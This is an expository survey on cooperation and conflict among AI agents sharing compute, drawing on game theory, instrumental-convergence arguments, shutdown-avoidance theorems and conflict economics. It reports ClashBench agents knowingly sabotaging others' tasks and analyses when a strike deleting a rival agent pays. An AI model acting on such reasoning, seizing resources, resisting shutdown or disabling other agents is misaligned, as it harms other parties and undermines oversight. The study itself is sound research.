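Differences between goals can make sharing more valuable without removing the incentive for one agent to take everything. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) describes a game in which one agent gets 1 for an apple and 0.5 for a pear, and the other agent's tastes are the reverse. With one fruit of each kind, the agents get 2 in total if each takes its favorite, but only 1.5 if one agent takes both. However, the agent that takes both gets 1.5 instead of 1, ignoring the penalty for moving.

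Trade can weaken that temptation, because it lets each agent benefit from what the other can do. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues trained agents with different tastes and abilities in a simulated fruit market (*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The agents had no built-in concept of trade, but they learned to produce fruit, exchange it and eat what they liked. Some became merchants, buying goods where they were cheap and carrying them to places where they were expensive.

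Johanson and colleagues also retell a 1958 story about how a pencil is made. Loggers in California cut the cedar, miners in Sri Lanka dig the graphite, and sailors carry it to the factory. None of them needs to care about pencils, or even know that they are helping to make one. If the drug company's agent sold its spare processor time every night, the freight agent would have a similar reason to leave that agent in working order.

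This reason applies to only some of the other agent's abilities. A buyer gains from its supplier's ability to produce, but not from the supplier's ability to sabotage the buyer's jobs or sell to a competitor. The reason also no longer applies if the buyer can take over the supplier's equipment and run it just as well. The market experiments were designed to study how trade emerges, so they don't show whether the agents would have traded if robbery had been easier.

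In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply the argument to humans and AI systems. They argue that under current law the two sides are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. These rights would allow many small trades over a long period, and Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from those trades to far exceed the gains from war.

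The same reasoning could apply between two AI agents, but it is somewhat circular, because trade gives agents a reason to respect each other's property and also requires some of that respect to begin. An agent is unlikely to deliver goods today for payment next week if the buyer can empty the seller's account. Salib and Goldstein's proposal relies on the law to secure this initial respect for property. Agents without a court or platform operator would need another way to make the first trades safe.

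### Restriction as a side effect

An agent can also restrict another without gaining anything from the restriction. In the grid-world study by Yang and colleagues, an assistant trained to help one user often reduced a bystander's empowerment, meaning its influence over what happened next. The bystander's reward was separate from the user's and was not used in the assistant's training.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment, which doesn't require knowing what the user wants, and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than it did with an assistant that moved at random.

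| What the assistant could do | Increase the user's empowerment | Infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

Greater ability sometimes reduced the harm. The assistants that tried to increase the user's empowerment did less damage when they could move any box, perhaps because they had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. Results for the two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistants were most capable.

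The difference was greatest when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to serve, and froze the bystander to remove it. The other assistant estimated the user's empowerment by assuming the bystander would move at random, so its estimate already included some disturbance and it had less reason to prevent it. Whether an agent gains from restricting a neighbor can thus depend on a technical detail of its objective unrelated to the neighbor.

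Much of the harm was less direct. In one layout, an assistant arranged boxes to form a narrow passage and stayed in it until the user came that way. Yang and colleagues note that assistants made such choices even when reversible or mutually beneficial actions were available.

They also prove that the bystander must lose overall if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough for the losses to outweigh any gains elsewhere. This follows almost directly from adding up the gains and losses. How often a real assistant would act this way has to be measured. The simulated bystanders were unusually easy to harm because they followed a fixed path-planning program and couldn't learn to avoid the assistant, complain to the user or offer anything in return.

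### Wanting power and taking it from others

Tarsney considers how much of this we should expect from agents whose goals we don't know by imagining an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose goals are drawn at random, in a way that favors no outcome over any other. The agent's power is the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one option offers all the lotteries of another and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

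But real options are rarely so easy to compare. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out a single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that finds nine outcomes excellent and one terrible will choose the first option and rule out the terrible one. An agent that finds only one outcome worth having will choose the second, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/4 rather than 1/9. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

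Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since almost any goal would make such power attractive. It may be of little use for predicting behavior when there are many agents, seeking power is risky, and none can hope to control everything. A non-interference norm has better prospects under those conditions.

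Tarsney also leaves open when an agent that wants power will want others to have less. If a group of friends ordering a pizza would all accept any topping one of them suggested, each has complete power over the order without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney finds it plausible that power becomes at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but does not prove it. The maze experiments provide an example of such rivalry, though only between a fully adapted agent and one that couldn't adapt.

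Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more skeptical and distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because people also care about fairness, the law and the welfare of others.

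Much of the paper is a critique of the theorems by Turner and colleagues, who inferred that agents tend to avoid being shut down because shutdown leaves them only one state to be in. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents should want to go there. But if a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike, we can't predict what it will do by counting states. For example, a hundred nearly identical idle containers wouldn't give the freight agent a hundred worthwhile options. The objection also applies to the grid experiments, where every joint state got its own random value.

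Thorstad further objects that a theorem about most ways of shuffling an agent's values doesn't show that the agent could easily have had those other values. Training doesn't pick goals at random. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument, similar to the argument from trade, that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

These objections seem strong against the claim that AI agents will probably try to take over the world, but they are much weaker evidence that agents won't interfere with each other in ordinary ways. Thorstad's objections don't refute Goal Realization, and a non-interference norm would be useful if agents pursue resources at others' expense even to a modest degree. Thorstad also points to the moral understanding of language models. When asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o refused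 and gave sensible reasons. But in the *ClashBench* tests, the agents often recognized that they were about to break somebody else's task and did it anyway.

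## When repeated dealings make restraint worthwhile

The programs that agents killed in the *ClashBench* tests could not retaliate. But the drug company's agent and the freight company's agent share their pool every day, so if one sabotages the other, the other can retaliate the next day. Game theorists usually explain cooperation between self-interested parties by this prospect of retaliation, and their explanation gives an exact condition for when restraint is worthwhile.

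### How much the future has to count

Suppose the two agents play the interference game once a day, and both use the "grim trigger" strategy (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*). Each agent refrains until it detects a violation, then interferes every day afterward. Let T be the payoff for interfering alone (5 in the example), R the payoff when both refrain (3), and P the payoff when both interfere (1). Let d be the daily discount factor, and q the probability that the victim detects a violation.

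An agent that interferes today gains T − R at once. If the victim notices, the violator gets P instead of R every day from tomorrow on. That stream of losses is as bad as losing (d + d² + d³ + …) × (R − P) today, and the sum in the first bracket equals d/(1 − d). Restraint is therefore at least as good as a violation if

d/(1 − d) ≥ (T − R) / (q × (R − P))

If the victim doesn't notice a violation, the agent faces the same choice again the next day. So if one violation isn't worthwhile, a series of them isn't either.

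With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and certain detection, the right-hand side is 1, so d must be at least 0.5. If the victim detects only half of all violations, the right-hand side doubles to 2, so d must be at least 0.67.

For software agents, d probably depends less on impatience than on the chance that the dealings will end because a job finishes or an owner switches providers. If d is the probability of another round, the agents can expect 1/(1 − d) rounds, including the current one. The table gives the lowest d at which restraint is worthwhile, with the expected number of rounds in brackets.

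| | Victim detects every violation | Victim detects half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation of 5 | 0.50 (2 rounds) | 0.67 (3 rounds) |
| Temptation of 9 | 0.75 (4 rounds) | 0.86 (7 rounds) |

These thresholds are low enough that two agents expecting to share a pool for a few weeks would meet all of them. But the calculation depends on the victim still being able to retaliate, which a strong enough attacker could prevent.

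It also assumes that the agents don't know which round will be the last. If the rental contract ends on a fixed date, neither agent has anything to lose by interfering on the final day. Both therefore expect interference that day whatever happens earlier, so they have no reason to refrain the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) notes that people often cooperate in long but finite games anyway. One explanation is that players aren't sure what their opponents are like. If the freight agent thinks there is a small chance that the drug company's agent will follow grim trigger regardless of its payoffs, it has a reason to refrain for most of a long contract. A few agents trained to keep the norm for its own sake could therefore lead others to interfere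 less.

### Paying the most tempted agent

The second row of the table could describe a freight company that owes heavy penalties for late deliveries, so a day with the whole pool is worth 9 to its agent. Suppose d is 0.7 and detection is certain. The drug company's agent needs only 0.5 and would be willing to refrain, but the freight agent needs 0.75 and would not. The drug company's agent can work this out, so it has no reason to refrain either. A norm meant to bind everyone therefore holds only if the agent most tempted to break it is willing to keep it.

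In a larger group, one such agent can affect many others. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which agents on a social network hear about violations from their neighbors. As conditions gradually changed, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly shrank from all the agents to none. This is plausible, because each agent refrains partly to keep the goodwill of others, and it has less goodwill to lose each time another agent stops cooperating.

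A side payment can solve the problem for the two agents in the pool. At the end of each day without a violation, the drug company's agent gives the freight agent some processing time overnight. Suppose this costs the giver 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the receiver. The freight agent now gets 3.5 for restraint, so its condition becomes

d/(1 − d) ≥ (9 − 3.5) / (3.5 − 1) = 2.2

and its threshold falls to 0.69. The drug company's agent gets 2.5 for restraint and still gets 5 if it interferes, because it then keeps the payment. Its right-hand side is 2.5/1.5, and its threshold rises to 0.63. Both agents are now willing to refrain at 0.7.

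At that discount factor, any transfer between 0.4 and 0.8 would work. When d is below two thirds, no transfer works, because one large enough to satisfy the freight agent would leave the drug company's agent too tempted to interfere. The transfer strengthens the freight agent's incentive to hold back by using up some of the other agent's surplus incentive. The workable range is wider if the overnight processors would otherwise sit idle, because the drug company's agent then gives up less than the freight agent gains.

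However, paying agents not to attack gives them a reason to exaggerate how much they want to. An agent with a temptation of 5 that could pass for one with 9 would collect 0.5 a day for restraint it would have shown anyway. Rewards are also less effective in large groups. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that voluntary provision of a public good is impossible in large populations where some members never contribute, even if those who do contribute can receive money for it.

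### What the folk theorem leaves open

Restraint is only one of many arrangements that repeated play can sustain, and the *folk theorem* describes the full set. A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the interference game this is 1, because an agent that interferes gets at least 1 whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, in a two-player game, any feasible pair of average payoffs above the reservation values can arise in equilibrium if both players are patient enough. The result holds for *perfect* equilibria, in which players always have an interest in carrying out their threats. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition to ensure that the group can reward those who punish.

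Grim trigger easily meets the requirement of perfection. Once each agent expects the other to interfere, interfering is its own best choice, so neither needs an extra reason to carry out the threat. Harsher punishments may leave the punisher worse off than if it hadn't punished, and it must then face a further threat to deter it from skipping them.

The theorem shows that a non-interference norm is possible but gives no reason to expect one. Mutual interference forever is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. Many unfair arrangements are equilibria too. Suppose both agents have a temptation of 5, and the freight agent interferes with the drug company's agent every second day while the drug company's agent never interferes. If either departs from this pattern, both interfere forever. The freight agent averages 4 a day and the drug company's agent averages 1.5. With a discount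 factor of 0.9, neither gains by departing from the pattern. The drug company's agent would get only 1 a day if it fought back, so the threat of retaliation keeps it from interfering, just as it would under a fair norm.

Conitzer and Oesterheld doubt that repetition is a complete solution for AI agents, partly because of the *equilibrium selection* problem, the question of which equilibrium to play. Patience makes this problem worse because it adds equilibria, including some in which one agent exploits the other.

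### Restraint among strangers

On a large platform, an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice, so a victim may never get a chance to retaliate. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even if each member knows only what has happened to it. Under a contagious strategy, each agent refrains from interfering until somebody interferes with it, and then interferes with everyone it meets. Its victims do the same, and the interference spreads until it reaches the original violator. If agents are patient enough, this prospect deters the first violation.

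Contagion may break down at the first victim, who may prefer to do nothing, as Pei (2023) points out in *Lecture 16*, a set of course notes on these results. After a single violation, the victim's next partner is almost certainly innocent, and interfering with that partner would spread the contagion faster. Kandori's solution requires that players lose so much by refraining against an interferer that victims would rather protect themselves. The required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows. In the interference game, the loss is only 1, so the solution would probably fail in a pool of any size.

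*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) removed this requirement by adding amnesties. After each round, all agents see the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all go back to refraining. Frequent amnesties make victims more willing to retaliate, because slowing the contagion matters less if it may soon end anyway. But they also weaken the deterrent. Ellison proved that, when agents are patient enough, some frequency of amnesty makes them willing both to refrain when nobody is infected and to retaliate once somebody is. The proof uses the fact that one more infected agent makes less difference when many others are already infected. An agent that is only just willing to refrain when nobody is infected will therefore want to interfere once somebody is.

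The agents could do without the shared random number by keeping a separate history for each day of the week, so that a violation on a Monday affects only later Mondays. If each day counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, each Monday counts only about 0.93 times as much as the one before. Very patient agents therefore behave less patiently and are less reluctant to retaliate.

Errors are a bigger problem. Under Kandori's strategy, one accidental violation eventually ends all cooperation. Ellison's version with amnesties survives small, independent errors, but only if they are rare relative to the size of the population. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) points out that if the population is large enough for at least one error per round, the share of cooperation that the agents can sustain falls to zero. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, a platform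 would reach that point at about ten thousand agents.

Agents that always interfere are worse still, because an amnesty doesn't change their behavior. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves that anonymous, randomly matched players cannot sustain cooperation if some of them may be of this kind, given a technical assumption about how many there are likely to be. An earlier version, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), reports that showing players each other's identities helps little in large groups. Cooperation still fails when (1 − d) × √N becomes large, where d is the discount factor and N is the size of the group. With a discount factor of 0.99, this quantity is 1 in a group of ten thousand and 10 in a group of a million. A community can avoid the problem by splitting into smaller groups, but its members then lose some opportunities to trade.

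Talking helps much more. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) considers players who remember their partners' identities but meet each one infrequently. If the players can't talk, a small chance that each is a committed defector prevents cooperation. Letting partners exchange messages that don't directly affect payoffs restores it. This result is encouraging for software agents, which can send messages very easily.

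Community enforcement seems best suited to small stakes. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) found that the best community enforcement strategies tolerate some apparent violations. But as errors become more common or violations more profitable, the players' welfare falls faster than in a fixed partnership. Where a violation would be very profitable, agents would do better to deal with the same few partners.

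### What a record has to contain

Kandori also proved a folk theorem for communities in which each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a license, that others update according to a fixed rule. A platform could easily attach such a label to each agent, but the label must contain the right information.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, compared two kinds of record. A *first-order* record depends only on what an agent did, while a *second-order* record also depends on what the agent's partners did to it. With a first-order record, an agent that interferes in retaliation looks the same as one that attacks an innocent partner. If the community punishes both, no agent will want to retaliate.

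How much this matters depends on the payoffs. In the interference game, interfering gains an agent 2 if its partner refrains and 1 if its partner interferes. For games like this, where a violation gains an agent more against a cooperative partner, Clark and colleagues found that first-order records support no cooperation, at least in the equilibria they consider robust. Second-order records are enough if agents live long and the records contain few errors. Agents in good standing refrain with one another and interfere with those in bad standing, which can eventually regain good standing. So a log of who killed which job could sustain the norm in this game if it also showed what the victim had done to the killer, but not otherwise.

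### Short lives and cheap names

A record of an agent's behavior has no effect on the agent if it will be gone before anybody reads the record. If an agent leaves with probability a after each round, then 1 − a works like a discount factor on future rounds. If an owner launches an agent for one job and then deletes it, a is 1 and threats to the agent's future can't deter it, so the threat has to be to the owner or to whatever else survives the job.

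An agent can also escape a bad record by changing its name. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players are matched at random, can see the full history attached to each name, and can change names freely. If newcomers were treated well, a player could interfere, change its name and start again. Established players therefore make newcomers "pay their dues" by sometimes interfering with them, while newcomers must not interfere in return. A violator that changes its name has to go through this treatment again, which removes the benefit of the change.

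If a share a of the players leaves each round, this arrangement loses a/(2 − a) of the payoff from full cooperation, or about 5 percent when a is one tenth. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better when players occasionally make errors and the population is large. The loss is small, but the newcomers bear it, and most of them have done nothing wrong. If agents can change names freely, the best norm they can sustain lets established agents restrict new ones.

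Charging for names avoids this but is unfair in a different way. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to rich ones, so a fee high enough to deter the rich keeps the poor out. Friedman and Resnick prefer to have a trusted intermediary issue each participant one permanent name. The intermediary could do this without learning which name belongs to whom by using a cryptographic method that works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter without letting the signer read it. For AI agents, the limit would have to be one name per owner.

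### Letting possession decide

Enforcing a norm does not settle which acts violate it, and agents sometimes need only a simple rule for who gives way. The standard model of such disputes is the hawk-dove game, which *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) traces to the biologist John Maynard Smith. Two players want a resource worth V. A hawk fights for it, while a dove shares it with another dove but gives it up to a hawk. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the resource or to suffer an injury that lowers its payoff by C.

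If V is 6 and C is 10, two hawks get −2 each on average, two doves get 3 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 6 while the dove gets 0. Neither type is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population of that type would not return to its former state after a few of the other type entered. In either case, the newcomers would do better than the residents.

Players could also follow a rule, which biologists call the "bourgeois" strategy, that whoever already holds the resource fights for it and whoever arrives second gives way. If each player is the holder half the time, two players who follow the rule get 3 each on average and never fight. A hawk that enters this population gets 6 when it is the holder and −2 when it isn't, for an average of 2. A dove shares when it is the holder and gets nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.5. Neither can spread, so the rule is stable. It works without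 memory, records or future meetings, as long as both players can see who was there first.

The opposite rule, that the holder always gives way, is just as stable in this model. Either rule works as long as the players see the same difference between them and respond to it in opposite ways. In the traffic simulation by Morales and colleagues, cars could follow a norm of giving way to the left or to the right. A car that gives way gets 0.7, a car that drives on while the other stops gets 1, and both get 0 if they collide. If all the others give way to the right, a car that does the same averages 0.85, while one that never gives way averages 0.5. The averages would be the same if all the others gave way to the left.

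A possession rule is self-enforcing only when a fight does more harm than the resource is worth. In the interference game, an agent whose partner interferes gets 1 by fighting back and 0 by giving way, so the rule alone would not prevent conflict. Agents could still use it to decide which acts should trigger retaliation. But the rule also rewards agents for taking processors early and keeping them, so an agent that usually arrives second would prefer a different one.

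### When agents prefer different norms

Suppose the pool could either give priority to whichever job uses the processors most productively or have the two agents take equal turns. The priority rule would give the drug company's agent 6 a day and the freight agent 2, while equal turns would give them 3 each. Both agents would prefer either rule to mutual interference, which gives them 1 each. The priority rule has the higher total, but equal turns are better for the worse-off agent. If each agent follows the rule it prefers, the freight agent will take a turn that the priority rule doesn't allow, and the drug company's agent will treat this as a violation. Under grim trigger, both then get 1 a day forever, even though each was trying to cooperate.

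Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of failure in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They represent rules like these as *welfare functions*, which rank outcomes by, for example, the total reward or the reward of the worse-off player. Normative disagreement arises when developers train their agents separately on different welfare functions. Some proposals are still unreasonable. For example, no impartial welfare function favors giving the players 1 and 11 over giving them 15 and 10. But reasonable welfare functions often rank outcomes differently when the players' situations differ.

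One study trained learning agents in several games and then paired agents that had never met. In games with a single cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents typically cooperated with their new partners. In games with several cooperative outcomes, they did slightly worse if both partners had the same welfare function and much worse if they didn't.

One of these games had two kinds of coin. The players had to work together to collect one kind, which gave the highest total reward but benefited one player more. Each player could also collect a coin of its own color without the other's help. An agent that cared about equality would let the disadvantaged player do so sometimes, while an agent that cared only about the total might punish that player for it. The table's rows show one player's principle and the columns show the other's. A score of 1 means the pair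 did as well as possible by at least one of the two principles.

| | Total reward | Equality | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different principles scored 0.12 with the principles assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped, probably because agents clash only when one claims more than the other thinks it is due. A disadvantaged player that cares only about the total never takes the extra coins that its partner would have allowed.

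The agents in the "either" row and column were *norm-adaptive*. When such an agent sees its partner do something unexpected, it first checks whether the partner might be following another principle on the agent's own list of acceptable ones. If so, the agent picks again from that list. It punishes only behavior that fits none of the principles on it. Making one agent norm-adaptive raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was changed.

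An agent that accepts either principle ends up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* includes a proof that strategies able to cooperate with a wider range of partners are generally also easier to exploit. Each developer might therefore prefer to release an agent that accepts only one principle and hope that the others are flexible. If all of them do so, the agents get the worst score again. The experiments also made the problem easier than it would be in practice, because the agents knew each other's rewards and the researchers supplied the list of principles by hand.

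More recent bargaining experiments use language models, which have all learned about fairness from human writing and may disagree less about what a fair outcome is. Different instructions can still make them disagree. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), pairs of driving agents reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials. They generally agreed more often when their instructions emphasized fairness than when both were told to be aggressive. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) has agents with opposing ethical theories divide resources. It argues that better training cannot remove such conflicts, because no single division satisfies all the theories.

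Language models often agree to poor deals. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested buying and selling agents on 160 tasks and found that they reached agreement easily, but usually not on an efficient deal, meaning one in which neither side could gain without the other losing. Claude reached an efficient deal only 21.2 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 14.5 percent. Each model reached a deal that was both efficient and fair about 8 percent of the time.

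One reason may be that models are too quick to divide things equally. In the negotiations described in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5 percent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome. The agents chose equal shares without asking each other what they needed. Agents from different developers could all arrive at equal division without discussion, which would spare them the conflicts that Stastny and colleagues observed. However, equal division doesn't work for the two agents in the processor pool.

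## What unequal and shifting power does to restraint

The threat of retaliation deters an agent only if its victim could still retaliate after the attack. Suppose the freight company's agent finds a way to delete the drug company's agent, along with its backups and its account with the pool. If this *decisive strike* succeeds, the drug company's agent can't retaliate, and the freight company's agent has the whole pool to itself for good.

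### When a strike pays

Suppose restraint is worth 3 a round to each agent. An agent that strikes and wins gets 6 a round from then on, and one that strikes and loses gets 0. If s is the chance of success and d the discount factor, striking pays when

s × 6/(1 − d) > 3/(1 − d)

The discount factor cancels, so striking is the better choice whenever s is above 0.5, however patient the agent is. In the repeated interference game, patience favored restraint because a violator gained for one day and then suffered a long series of losses. After a decisive strike, both victory and defeat are lasting, so a more patient agent gives more weight to both equally.

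Now add a one-off cost of 4, such as the processing time the attacker spends on preparing. The condition becomes

s > 0.5 + (2/3) × (1 − d)

The attacker needs a 0.83 chance of success at a discount factor of 0.5, but only 0.57 at 0.9. Patience now makes attack more attractive, because the attacker bears the losses from attacking once and benefits from victory in every later round.

Fear of attack can start a war that neither agent wants. Suppose d is 0.5 and whoever strikes first wins 80 percent of the time. Lasting peace is worth 6 in total and a first strike is worth 0.8 × 12 − 4 = 5.6, so neither agent would attack a neighbor it trusted. But an agent that waits and suffers the first strike can expect only 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. If it thinks the chance that the other is about to strike is more than one in nine, it does better to strike first.

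These figures probably overstate the danger in today's processor pools, because a strike is decisive only if it also disables whoever backs the victim. The drug company could restore its agent from a copy kept elsewhere and then sue the freight company.

### Dividing effort between production and fighting

An agent's chance of winning depends partly on how much it prepares. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, and Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, studied agents that must divide their resources between producing things and fighting over them, with no authority to protect anyone's property. The most common formula in this literature, according to the survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), *Economics of Conflict*, gives agent 1's chance of winning as

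p = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

G₁ and G₂ are the amounts the two agents spend on arms, and m measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. An agent with twice its rival's arms wins two thirds of the time if m is 1, but 59 percent if m is 0.5.

Suppose two agents each have ten processor-hours a day. Each hour not spent on arms produces one unit of output, and the agents fight over their combined output. With m equal to 1, each spends five hours on arms in equilibrium. Together they produce 10 units instead of the 20 they would produce without arms, and each can expect to get 5. Neither can safely disarm, because under this formula even a slightly armed agent always beats an unarmed one.

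Unequal resources make little difference to the outcome. If one agent has twelve hours and the other has eight, both still spend five on arms and expect 5 units of output. Hirshleifer called this the "paradox of power". The poorer agent has less output of its own to lose and more of its rival's to win, so it spends a larger share of its hours on arms.

Unequal productivity matters more, and it favors the less productive agent. Suppose both agents again have ten hours, but one produces four times as much per hour. That agent gives up more output for each hour it spends on arms, so it spends about 4.2 hours on them while its rival spends 8.3. It wins only a third of the time and expects 8.3 units of output, while its rival expects 16.7. If neither armed and each kept what it produced, they would get 40 and 10. The less productive agent would therefore reject a norm that only protected each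 agent's output. But disarmament raises total output from 25 to 50, so the more productive agent could give its rival 10 units a day to accept the norm. They would then have 30 and 20, more than either expects from fighting.

Total disarmament can be an equilibrium if small advantages in arms matter little. Skaperdas found that even agents that deal with each other only once can avoid conflict, although one may still dominate the other. In a second common formula, the odds depend on the difference between the agents' arms instead of the ratio, so an unarmed agent still has a nearly even chance against a lightly armed one. When two equally productive agents have ten hours each, neither will arm first if the first hour spent on arms would raise its chance of winning by less than about 2.5 percentage points.

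Hirshleifer gives two conditions for anarchy to remain stable. Extra fighting effort must bring strongly diminishing returns, and everyone's income must stay above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise anarchy breaks down into disorder or gives way to a more organized system, such as a hierarchy. Software agents could easily fail both conditions. An attack program that works on one machine may work on thousands of others with almost no extra effort, and an agent that needs six hours a day to run its job can't survive on five. Some cases may still be stable. *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990) describes at least one abstract world in which self-interested states with no outside enforcer don't eliminate one another, though its states can also join forces against an aggressor.

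### Arming without fighting

If war would destroy half of their output, two armed agents both prefer to divide it peacefully, and how they divide it affects how much they arm. The table applies the formulas in Garfinkel and Skaperdas to two equally productive agents with ten hours each and m equal to 1.

| Arrangement | Hours each spends on arms | Output each expects |
|---|---|---|
| War that destroys half the output | 5 | 2.5 |
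| Peaceful division according to the odds of winning | 5 | 5 |
| Peaceful division that splits the gain from avoiding war equally | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| No arms | 0 | 10 |

If two agents divide what they are contesting according to their odds of winning a fight, arms are as useful in bargaining as in war. An equal split makes arms less useful, so both agents buy fewer. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that norms against relying on threats can leave everyone better off even when nobody can enforce disarmament. A non-interference norm could therefore be worth having even if it only reduced the influence of threats on the terms of a deal.

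Agents can lose this preference for settlement when they care about the future. In a two-period version of the model, two equal agents compete for a fixed resource, and a war in the first period eliminates the loser, so the winner does not need to arm in the second. If m is 1 and the second period counts as much as the first, both agents prefer war whenever it destroys less than 20 percent of the resource. This threshold falls as the agents care less about the future, to about 14 percent if the second period counts half as much as the first.

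### When the stronger simply take

In *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein leave out the contest. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one at no cost. Each agent can use only a limited amount, so the strongest takes the bundle it likes best and leaves the rest. The next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on. The result is an equilibrium because no agent wants anything that a weaker agent holds.

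Under standard assumptions, this equilibrium is efficient, meaning nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Piccione and Rubinstein compare it with a market, where initial wealth has the role that strength has in the jungle. In the processor pool, the stronger agent takes six processors and the weaker is left with four that it can't use. Neither agent fights or wastes anything on arms.

The stronger agent has no reason to accept a non-interference norm here, because the weaker one can neither threaten it nor offer it anything it couldn't take. But this result holds only if the goods already exist. An agent that expects to lose everything it makes will stop making it, so a strong agent that wants a steady supply would gain by taking less, if it could convince the weaker one that it would continue to do so. An agent with unlimited appetite would also change the outcome, since it would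 leave nothing for anyone else.

### Why rational agents fight

Wars are puzzling because they destroy some of what both sides want. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources at stake and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can then expect an average of 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational parties ever fail to find such a division, and examined three possible reasons.

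The first is private information. Suppose each agent has secretly found a flaw in the other's defenses and puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent. Each then expects 56 percent from war, and no division can give both that much. They could tell each other what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. Proving strength is also risky for software agents, because an agent that proves it has found a flaw shows its rival what to repair.

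The stakes may also be indivisible, like the block of six processors that each agent needs. But agents can often settle such disputes by taking turns, drawing lots or paying compensation, and Fearon found indivisibility less convincing than the other explanations.

In a commitment problem, the parties can find a division that both prefer to war but can't trust each other to keep to it. Agents whose capabilities grow at different speeds are especially likely to have this problem. Suppose the pool is worth 6 a round and the discount factor d is 0.9, so all its rounds together are worth 60. The drug company's agent would win a war today with probability 0.7, and attacking costs 4, so attacking today is worth 0.7 × 60 − 4 = 38 to it. Tomorrow the freight company will install a better model, and from then on the odds will be even.

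A permanent agreement to give the drug company's agent two thirds of the pool would be worth 40 to it and 20 to the freight agent. Both would prefer this to a war today, from which they could expect 38 and 18. But after the upgrade, the freight agent could expect 0.5 × 60 − 4 = 26 from attacking, so it would no longer settle for 20. The drug company's agent can foresee this. Even if the freight agent gave up the whole pool today and kept only the 26 it could win by force tomorrow, the drug company's agent would get 6 + 0.9 × 34 = 36.6. This is less than the 38 it could expect from a war today, so it attacks now.

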